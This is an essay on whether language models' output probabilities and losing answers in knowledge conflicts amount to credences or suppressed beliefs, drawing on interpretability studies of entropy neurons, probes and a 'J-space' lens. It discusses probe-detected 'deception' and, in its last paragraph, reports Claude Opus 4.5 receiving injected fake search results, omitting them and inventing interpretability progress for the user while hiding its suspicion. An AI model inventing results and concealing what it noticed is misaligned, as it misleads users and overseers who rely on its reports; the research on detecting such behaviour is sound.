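On average, the competing mechanisms' contributions do reflect their reliability to some extent. Models that Longpre and colleagues trained on passages that often lacked the answer relied more on memory afterwards. In another case, researchers planted contradictory biographies in four models, with one biography for each university. The models had no reason to favor either university, so the right credence was 50 to 50, and the competing heads produced roughly that split.

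Training explains both the successes and the failures, since it rewards a model for predicting the next word. The contribution of a copying head should therefore settle near the rate at which texts repeat themselves in that sort of context, and a statement that has appeared twice in a text may well appear a third time. So 60% for "Google" could be an accurate estimate of how the text continues, even though it is far too high as a probability that Google developed the iPhone. Keeling and Street consider whether talk of a model's confidence is only shorthand for claims about which token comes next. They reject this as an account of what researchers mean, because researchers attribute credences to models about spatial layouts, films and much else. The shorthand interpretation may still be the most defensible one for the iPhone prompt.

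### Neurons that adjust the spread

How spread out the output probabilities are also depends on parts of the network that favour neither answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last MLP layer, where a neuron is one of the key-value pairs that make up the layer. Some of these neurons, which earlier researchers had named entropy neurons, have large output weights but barely affect any token's logit directly.

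Entropy neurons work through the final normalisation. In GPT-2 small, they write almost exclusively to about a dozen directions in the residual stream that the unembedding matrix almost completely ignores. This makes the final vector larger, so the network divides it by a larger number, and the gaps between the logits shrink. If the divisor doubled in model A, the margin of 0.4 would fall to 0.2, and "Google" would still come first, with 55%.

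To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the divisor free to change and with it held fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, holding the divisor fixed removed most of the effect. They found entropy neurons in models from five families, the largest model having 7 billion parameters. Logit attribution with a fixed divisor misses these neurons.

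One neuron in GPT-2 small appears to lower the model's confidence when it copies earlier text. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one, so that the model could predict the second half with great confidence. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its usual level during the repeat, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Disabling the strongest induction head reduced the neuron's activity, and disabling two more with it brought the activity close to its level on the first reading. On ordinary web text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions and made confidently wrong ones less confident.

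So a 60 to 40 split need not mean the evidence was close. The margin might have been 1.0, which gives a 73 to 27 split, before a larger divisor shrank it. A defender of credences can welcome this, because it is sensible to lower one's confidence in situations that often produce errors. But the neuron responds to repetition in general, so it would also shrink the margin when the repeated sentence is true.

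Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons can change the ratio between the answers' probabilities. If "Apple" is the more common token, such a neuron shifts the odds between the companies for a reason unrelated to phones.

### Entropy neurons in a knowledge conflict

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, asked whether entropy neurons help a model choose between its memory and the prompt. They used prompts like the iPhone one, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations. In the small model Phi-1.5, they fixed 12 of the 8,192 neurons in the last MLP layer. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of other neurons.

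The paper concludes that entropy neurons suppress copying, but the effects are small. Holding the neurons at fixed values changed the source of the answer on 0.1% (Pythia-1.4B) to 1.0% (Phi-1.5) of prompts. The table shows how often the answer changed to the copied one, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | From neither answer to the copied one | From the remembered answer to the copied one |
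|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

In four of the five models, the neurons mostly held back copying when the model had given some third answer. Mistral-7B and Phi-1.5 were the only models in which fixing them turned remembered answers into copied ones more often than fixing random neurons did. Pushing the neurons to extreme values had far larger effects, the largest in Llama-3-8B, where the answer's source changed on 99.5% of prompts, but values that far from normal may simply damage the model.

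We should expect such small numbers if these neurons mainly rescale the logits, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking and Tighidet and colleagues recorded only the top-ranked answer. Tracking the log-odds of the copied and remembered answers would better test whether entropy neurons change how confident a model is during a conflict.

### Signals that a conflict exists

A juror who is 60% sure because two witnesses disagree usually knows that they disagree, but the 60% figure doesn't include that information. If a model carries a separate signal that its sources conflict, researchers might be able to use it to distinguish model A from model B without removing a pathway.

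In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer it remembered. At each layer, they trained a probe to distinguish the two cases using the activations at the last position. The probe did no better than chance in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8, and peaked at about 90% accuracy around layer 14, before the model had produced a word.

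Zhao and colleagues trained another probe, on the contradictory passages only, to predict which source the model would follow. Its accuracy kept rising until layer 16. They infer that the network settles on a source after it has detected the conflict. From about layer 20, more of the activations' size was also concentrated in a few numbers when the model followed the passage.

It is less certain what the conflict probe detects. The main results come from NQSwap, Longpre and colleagues' dataset of passages with swapped names. Swapping a name may make a passage inconsistent with its remaining details, so a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting that inconsistency, without any comparison between the text and the model's memory. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the signal. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*,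 a follow-up by the same group, probe accuracy falls in the later layers, where the two answers separate.

Bae and colleagues also present their probes as a way to detect conflicts, but they trained them to predict whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt, which is closer to Zhao and colleagues' other question. The probes did well on the kind of task they were trained on. When trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested on Python problems, they stayed near 50% accuracy in most layers and reached at most 80.65%, in the upper-middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Probes that could detect more complex patterns didn't transfer much better. A general signal that sources disagree should transfer from capitals to code more easily than this, although the larger model shows some sign of one.

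### When output probabilities could be credences

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that output probabilities can express credences under certain conditions. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false, whereas someone who imagines being a head chef makes no mistake by not being one. On their account, the states of a model trained only to predict text are defective when they predict text badly, not when they are false, even if they happen to represent the world. Such a model has no beliefs, and so no credences. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for the same states and turn them into beliefs.

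Their measure of credence doesn't use the completion of a sentence. It uses the model's answer to a direct question, "Is it the case that $p$?" Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and $ds(p)$ the total for all the ways of saying no. Then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model gives 36% to "yes" and its equivalents, 24% to "no" and its equivalents, and 40% to replies that avoid the question, its credence is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24), or 0.6. This measure captures only the beliefs a model reveals, and Hofweber and colleagues say it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

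They also argue that models trained for truth ought to have coherent credences, using a result that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. A set of credences can be scored by adding up the squared distance of each from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better. If a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, it scores 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if the statement is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whichever statements are true, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

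On this account, the split after the iPhone prompt isn't a credence, because it comes from a completion and nobody trained GPT-2 or the base Pythia models for truth. The definition also doesn't depend on mechanism. If models A and B were both trained for truth and both gave 60% when asked directly, they would have the same credence, no matter how much the mechanisms behind A's answer conflicted.

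Hofweber and colleagues think the rule of updating credences by Bayes' theorem doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that perceives nothing. This weakens the argument from adding logits, which treats the sentence in the prompt as something like testimony. But they are discussing retraining and editing, which change a model's beliefs from outside. A sentence that the model processes while answering is a better candidate for evidence, since humans learn most of what they know from other people's sentences.

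### Keeling and Street's doubts

Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the current evidence inconclusive. Probes that separate true from false statements show that a model carries information about truth, but the state carrying it might not be belief-like and might not come in degrees. Their stronger criticism is that even if a model has credences, we may have no reliable way to measure them.

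A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but credences are in propositions, so we need a rule that connects the two. Taking the probability of "Yes" fails because "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes. Adding up all the affirmative tokens fails because some probability goes to irrelevant words. Dividing the affirmative total by the total for affirmative and negative tokens is essentially Hofweber and colleagues' formula, and Keeling and Street reject that too. Tokens such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the proposition, and the formula ignores them. If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them into one number.

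Hofweber and colleagues leave expressions of confidence out of their measurement so that they can ask whether a model that outputs "I am certain" really has a high credence. They couldn't ask this if the words were part of the measurement. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show that the remaining ratio measures the credence.

The output also depends on the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Model A gives "Google" 55% at a temperature of 2 and 69% at 0.5. A model's beliefs shouldn't depend on a number that users choose. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the value in training. Entropy neurons have a similar effect but act inside the network, so on this view their adjustments are part of the model's own confidence and we have no reason to undo them.

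Rewording poses a difficult objection to treating an output probability as a degree of belief. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and any rule for reading a credence from these outputs has to pick one. A defender could reply that people's survey answers also shift with the wording, and we still credit people with credences. That reply works for a shift from 60% to 65%, which is noise around a credence, but a shift from 0% to 95% is hard to describe that way.

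### Telling the readings apart

Rewording the prompt is therefore the easiest test. *Task Matters* (2025) uses a version of it, and counts something as a model's belief only if the model gives the same answer to every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. The paper always takes the model's most probable answer, so it tests whether the answer is stable but not whether the model's degree of confidence is stable. To test for credences, we would compare the log-odds across wordings, some that repeat the false sentence word for word and some that don't. If model A's 0.4 depends on a verbatim match, changing the wording should move it much further than it moves model B's.

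Removing a pathway shows whether strong opposing contributions lie behind a weak preference. Real networks won't match the arithmetic of model A, because later components compensate for a missing one and, as Li and colleagues found, some heads switch from promoting one answer to promoting the other. A large swing towards "Apple" would still show that there had been a contest, but it wouldn't rule out a credence, because the juror with two strong witnesses has a credence too.

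To test whether a model settles the contest by weighing evidence, researchers could compare the effects of adding information that bears on a source's reliability with the effects of adding information that doesn't. They could write one prompt saying that the first sentence comes from a list of common errors, another stating the sentence twice, and a third adding unrelated text of the same length. A model that weighed evidence would give the first sentence less weight in the first version and change nothing in the other two. The warning should not include an instruction to ignore the sentence, since a model can follow an instruction without reassessing anything. In the models Fouilhé and colleagues tested, repetition and unrelated text often have large effects, which is already some evidence against reading the output probability as a degree of belief.

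Related questions can test whether the model's credence is about the world or only about the next word. If the false sentence stays in the prompt, the model can be asked who was chief executive of the iPhone's developer when the phone went on sale in 2007. A model that is 60% confident that Google developed the iPhone should favour Eric Schmidt over Steve Jobs to about the same degree, and should answer "yes" about 60% of the time when asked whether Google developed it. If it names Jobs and answers "no", the 60% was only about the next word. An in-between result would be harder to interpret because, as Hofweber and colleagues point out, a model trained on contradictory text may be inconsistent precisely because it learned that text well. To find out whether this explains the inconsistency, they propose training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose contradictions the researchers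 control. In their early results from one such model, its probabilities tracked how incoherent the training data was.

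## Is the losing answer a suppressed belief of the model?

Suppose a model says that Google developed the iPhone and then, in the same reply, gives Cupertino as the developer's headquarters. It is tempting to conclude that the model believed all along that Apple developed the phone, and that something inside it kept the belief out of its first answer. The argument for this conclusion has three steps:

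1. The losing pathway carries the content that Apple developed the iPhone.
2. This content would have guided the output if another component had not blocked it.
3. Any content that would guide a system but for an internal block is a suppressed belief of that system.

If the argument works, it also raises a question about the model's honesty, because a person who believes one thing and asserts another is often lying. But each step of the argument goes beyond what the competition experiments show.

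### What the losing pathway carries

Logit attribution measures how much a component raises the score of the token "Apple". The belief that Apple developed the iPhone connects a company to a phone by a particular relation, and it can be true or false. A component might raise "Apple" only because the word often appears near "iPhone" in the training text. Such a component would raise "Apple" just as much after "The iPhone's biggest rival is". Some heads in Pythia-2.8b similarly promote "basketball" on a prompt about Michael Jordan's country.

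The whole recall process is a better candidate for a belief than any single head. According to Geva and colleagues, the attribute the network extracts depends on the relation as well as the subject. When Meng and colleagues edited a model to link the Space Needle with Paris, the change carried over to reworded prompts, which suggests that the stored link isn't tied to one sentence. If the model has the content that Apple developed the iPhone, that content belongs to a set of components working together, and a head that raises the score of "Apple" is at most one part of that set.

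### Right answers that models recognise but do not give

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J with what probes could read from their activations, using yes-or-no questions, science exam questions and simple factual claims. In one example, a model gives "yes" a high probability as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe on its activations favours "no". The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three sets. For GPT-J, their lead was less than one percentage point on the yes-or-no questions and more than 20 on the factual claims.

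Some earlier researchers had compared disagreements between a model's output and a probe to deception. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In confabulation, the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe has low confidence. In heterogeneity, the model does better on some questions and the probe on others. In "deception", the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe in the right one. They use the word "deception" only for consistency with earlier work.

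Only "deception" looks like a suppressed belief, and it was common only on the factual claims. The models answered those correctly only 50% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and the probe made many errors too. The researchers think a better prompt would probably have changed the result. They also found that a weighted average of the probe's and the model's predictions beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the models' answers contained information that the probe missed. They write that confident disagreement between the probe and the model is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

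Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make a stronger case that models know more than they express. They asked three chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, artists' record labels and books' authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right answer if it was missing. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

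$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. Two right candidates and four wrong ones made eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three of them correctly, so $K$ was 0.375. Scores from asking the model whether each candidate was true ranked five correctly, and the probe's scores ranked all eight correctly.

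On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that the models hold information they rarely express. It is weaker evidence that something blocked an answer, because the probe read activations from a run in which the candidate answer was already in the input, whereas the model had to produce "Volvo Buses" from the question alone. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, as Elga and Rayo's example of Jack and apartment 23-H illustrates. The experiment doesn't show that any component raised "Volvo Buses" when the model had to answer, or that another lowered it. In Llama, asking whether an answer was true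 brought out most of what the probe could find, so a different question was enough to elicit much of its hidden knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues also point out that their definition leaves out related facts. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should also know that Paris is in France. The researchers didn't test whether the models' hidden answers had such connections.

### What a probe may be tracking

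A probe can also succeed by tracking something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two published probing methods failed on negated sentences in the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. A probe trained on labelled statements did little better than guessing on negated facts, even when its training data included other negated statements and the same facts without negation.

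The other method uses no labels. It looks for a probe of the activations that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that are each close to 0 or 1 and add up to 1. The resulting probes met both requirements, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the network's last layer, the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. It gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04, which is almost perfectly coherent but unrelated to whether the sentences are true.

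If a probe tracks what most people believe, its disagreement with the output doesn't show that the model has contradicted its own belief.

A probe can be accurate without detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster gets every stock right by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the reversed predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his original ones. A probe could likewise turn a model's activations into correct answers that the model never uses.

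*Inside-Out* partly guards against this problem because its probe has to rank several answers to the same question, which a probe that tracked only sentence style could not do. A probe that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would still rank "Volvo Buses" first, though word overlap would rarely help with questions about spouses or authors. The larger gap is that the researchers didn't change the state that the probe reads to see whether the model's answers changed with it.

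### Whether removing a block reveals an answer or creates one

An intervention on a network can reveal a property the network already had or give it a new one. A vase packed in foam is fragile even though it won't break there, and unpacking it reveals that fragility. A rubber ball dipped in liquid nitrogen shatters when dropped because the cold made it brittle.

In the experiment with planted biographies, researchers zeroed the specialised heads that favoured the altered university or employer, and the models usually gave the original one. This resembles unpacking the vase. Boosting two heads in GPT-2 small fivefold is closer to freezing the ball. The network never runs those heads at that strength on its own, and the boost often produced a word that was neither answer. The output after such a boost is therefore weak evidence of what the model was disposed to output before.

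A block also has to act against the losing answer. In GPT-2 small, "Apple" loses the iPhone contest mostly because copying heads raise the score of "Google". Raising "Google" by 2 and lowering "Apple" by 2 change the log-odds between them equally, so you can't tell from the log-odds which happened, but only lowering "Apple" is a block.

Sometimes there is little of the losing answer to block. When Paraselli and colleagues named a building in the text, the false statement weakened what the MLP layers added at the building's name, so the model may never have fully retrieved the country it had stored. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right option never gained a strong lead when a user stated a wrong opinion.

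The banned-word prompts fit the argument best. Llama-2-7b-chat could complete the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge with "California", but when the prompt banned that word, particular components lowered the word's score. An ordinary change to the prompt can lift the ban, so no component has to run at an artificial strength.

### Blocked contents that nobody believes

Even if a model does block an answer, that doesn't make the answer a belief. Someone who has just moved house may start to write their old address on a form and then stop. They would have finished writing it if nothing had intervened, but they don't believe they still live there.

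Similarly, in GPT-2 small, attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of "Google" on the few iPhone prompts where "Apple" wins. If content counted as a suppressed belief whenever it would have guided the output without an internal block, the model would have a suppressed belief that Google developed the iPhone. That conclusion is implausible, because "Google" is just a word copied from the prompt. So blocked content is a suppressed belief only if it was already a belief.

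We therefore need independent evidence of the belief, such as its effect on the model's other answers. If the model outputs "Google" but the link to Apple still affects those other answers, the losing content functions partly as a belief. If every answer fits Google, "Apple" is only a candidate that scored too low to be chosen.

Consistent use may still not be enough to make an answer a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point to the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it, as a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial. Beliefs stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence, while acceptances vary with what is practically at stake. Friedman and Duede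 doubt that current probes can separate the two, because both affect predictions, can occur across many topics, and are fairly coherent.

Another reading of the iPhone prompt is that, to continue the text, the model might accept that Google developed the phone while still believing that Apple did. It would then be setting its belief aside, as the lawyer does with doubts, and no part of the network would have to suppress it. Researchers could test this by keeping the evidence fixed and varying the purpose of the answer, for example by using a parody in one prompt and a reference book in another.

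### Books, behaviour and inner states

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask which answer the model really believes. The Decoder quotes Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, who compares a self-contradicting model to a book that calls pizza the best food on page five and pasta the best food on page 17. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks, or to call either "Apple" or "Google" the model's suppressed belief.

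The comparison to a book suits base models such as GPT-2 well, since they learned to continue texts by writers who disagreed with one another. It works best when a model gives different answers to different prompts. It fits less well within one forward pass, because the pages of a book don't affect each other, whereas head L10H7 lowers the score of a word that earlier heads have raised. A book also can't apply what page five says to a question its author never considered. Researchers can measure how far a model can do this with a recalled fact.

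Friedman and Duede want such measurements to come first. They propose that researchers answer many of the pressing questions about language models by observing what the models do in varied contexts, while largely setting aside whether the models have mental states. They argue that researchers who do want to identify such states also need these observations to rule out rival explanations. They suggest varying a model's training and instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and the earlier conversation. They borrow an example from neuroscience: nobody would discover flight by studying a single feather. They don't reject research on mechanisms, but on their view a losing score in one forward pass would reveal little by itself about what a model believes.

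Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a test of this behavioural kind. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case they used 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision, and others offered a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with one number $z$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assume

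$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model decides "yes", and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants fitted for that prompt. If $\alpha_j$ is −2.8 and $\beta_j$ is 4, the model says "yes" about 6% of the time when $z$ is 0.5 and about 94% of the time when it is 0.8. The switch comes at a $z$ of about two thirds.

For highly capable models, a $z$ inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well, putting 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, so the responses gave no sign of a second belief that conflicted with the first. But none of the three tasks gave the model a false statement that contradicted a fact from its training,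 which is where we would expect a second belief to appear.

The method could be extended to knowledge conflicts by inferring $z$ from a model's answers to related questions while the false sentence stays in the prompt. If that $z$ strongly favoured Apple and the model still completed the sentence with "Google", the completion would conflict with what its other answers imply. This would define an unexpressed belief by the model's behaviour, without requiring any claim about what each attention head did.

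Someone with a representational account of belief will reply that behaviour is only evidence of belief. People have beliefs they never voice, and on this view an internal state with the right causes and effects is a belief whatever the output is. Levinstein and Herrmann also explain why behaviour is a poor guide in this case. A model's behaviour consists almost entirely of producing tokens, and everything in the prompt can influence them, so no prompt can reveal what the model really thinks free of the prompt's own influence. If we ask a related question about the iPhone's developer, the model may still answer in keeping with the false sentence.

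The two sides disagree less about the iPhone example than this suggests. On the representational account, a state counts as a belief partly because the system can draw inferences with it, and those inferences affect its answers to some questions. The two sides differ when training has kept a fact out of every output even though internal computations still use it. A representationalist could call that a belief, while a researcher who relies on behaviour would have no evidence of one.

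### Whether the losing answer can reach a report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) identifies a small part of the residual stream whose contents a model can put into words. A further test could check whether the losing answer appears there. Most of the paper's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far larger and more capable than GPT-2 or Pythia.

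The researchers built a new lens to find this part. The logit lens reads an intermediate vector as if it were already in the output format. The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change in the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final vector at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

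Multiplying an intermediate vector by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix ranks words by how strongly the vector disposes the model to say them, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The paper uses the term "J-space" for what these directions can express.

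In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered, and when the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%, although the J-space part carried only 6% to 7% of the variation.

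The same swap could show whether the model uses a losing answer. Researchers would look for "Apple" in the middle layers while the model processes the false iPhone prompt. If they found it, they would replace its direction with Microsoft's and ask the model where the iPhone's developer has its headquarters. A change from Cupertino to Redmond would show that the model had been using the recalled company, which a probe alone can't show.

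Finding "Apple" in the J-space would not be enough to show that the model believes Apple developed the phone. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens ranked "orange" first, though the model had no reason to believe anything new about oranges. The lens also reads single tokens, so it would show "Apple" but not the whole claim.

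The absence of "Apple" from the J-space wouldn't show that the model lacked the belief, either. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the information that guided its writing didn't have to pass through the J-space. The researchers also class one-step recall of facts among the tasks that can run without the J-space, although removing the most active directions made the model much worse at one set of trivia questions. "Apple" might therefore compete for the output without becoming reportable.

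Asking about the losing answer can also change whether it is in the J-space. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of a certain width, numbers were almost absent from the J-space, but they appeared when it was asked how long a line was. Researchers would therefore have to look for "Apple" in the original run, before asking any follow-up question that could introduce it.

Deliberately withholding an answer may be different. In one task, the model needed directions in the earlier layers of the J-space to avoid mentioning a concept, but not to name it. If this holds more widely, a model has to represent an answer in a reportable form before it can withhold it.

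### Four losing answers

The table applies these tests to four cases from the competition experiments. Each verdict concerns the losing answer.

| Losing answer | Representational account | Dispositional account | Interpretive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Microsoft", copied from "Microsoft Office 2007" | No. The pathway carries a word from the prompt. | No, unless the model names the developer when the product's name doesn't. | No. Copying explains the answer. |
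| "Warsaw", recalled but beaten by a false "London" | Possibly, if other inferences use it while "London" wins. | Partly. The model gives it on some prompts and not on others. | Often yes. The model may know the capital and go along with the text. |
| The right label midway through GPT-J, before false examples prevail | Possibly, but the network may be using it to choose the wrong label. | Partly. The model labels texts better after correct examples. | Partly. It may recognise the category and follow the examples' labels. |
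| "California", banned by an instruction | Probably, though nobody has tested its use in other inferences. | Yes. The model gives it when nothing bans it. | Yes. It knows the answer and obeys the ban. |

The copied "Microsoft" is not a belief, because the pathway that copies it carries no content about who developed anything. "Warsaw" may be a belief, but in most of these experiments it is outweighed more than blocked. It also counts as a belief only if the model can recall the fact without the false sentence, which rules out many prompts for the smallest models. The correct label in GPT-J may not be suppressed, because the network may need it as a step towards the false label. In that case, it still guides the output. "California" comes closest to a suppressed belief on every account.

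An output that contradicts a belief is dishonest only if the speaker presents it as true to someone relying on it. Liu and colleagues add that human deception involves a kind of model of what other people think that they say GPT2-XL and GPT-J don't show. If a false "Google" beats the copied "Microsoft", the output can't be dishonest, because there was no belief for it to contradict. The wrong labels aren't dishonest either, because they continue a pattern the user supplied.

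A base model that predicts "London" over "Warsaw" is only continuing a text, and no one has asked it for the truth. But if a user sincerely asked a chat model for Poland's capital, and the model repeated a document's false answer while relying on "Warsaw" elsewhere in its reply, we could reasonably call that dishonest, unless the user had told it to answer only from the document.

In the "California" case, whether the model is dishonest depends on who knows about the ban. A reply of "Florida" doesn't deceive a user who imposed the ban, and a model that says it can't give the answer is withholding it openly. But if a company's hidden instructions banned the right answer and the model told a user who didn't know this that the bridge is in Florida, that would be the clearest case of dishonesty among the four.

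In a related incident in Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research during a safety test and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. As the model read them, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply left the results out and reported progress in interpretability that it had invented. Its suspicion had reached the reportable part of the network, but the model kept it from the user. The lens's words don't show whether the model also represented its own report as false.
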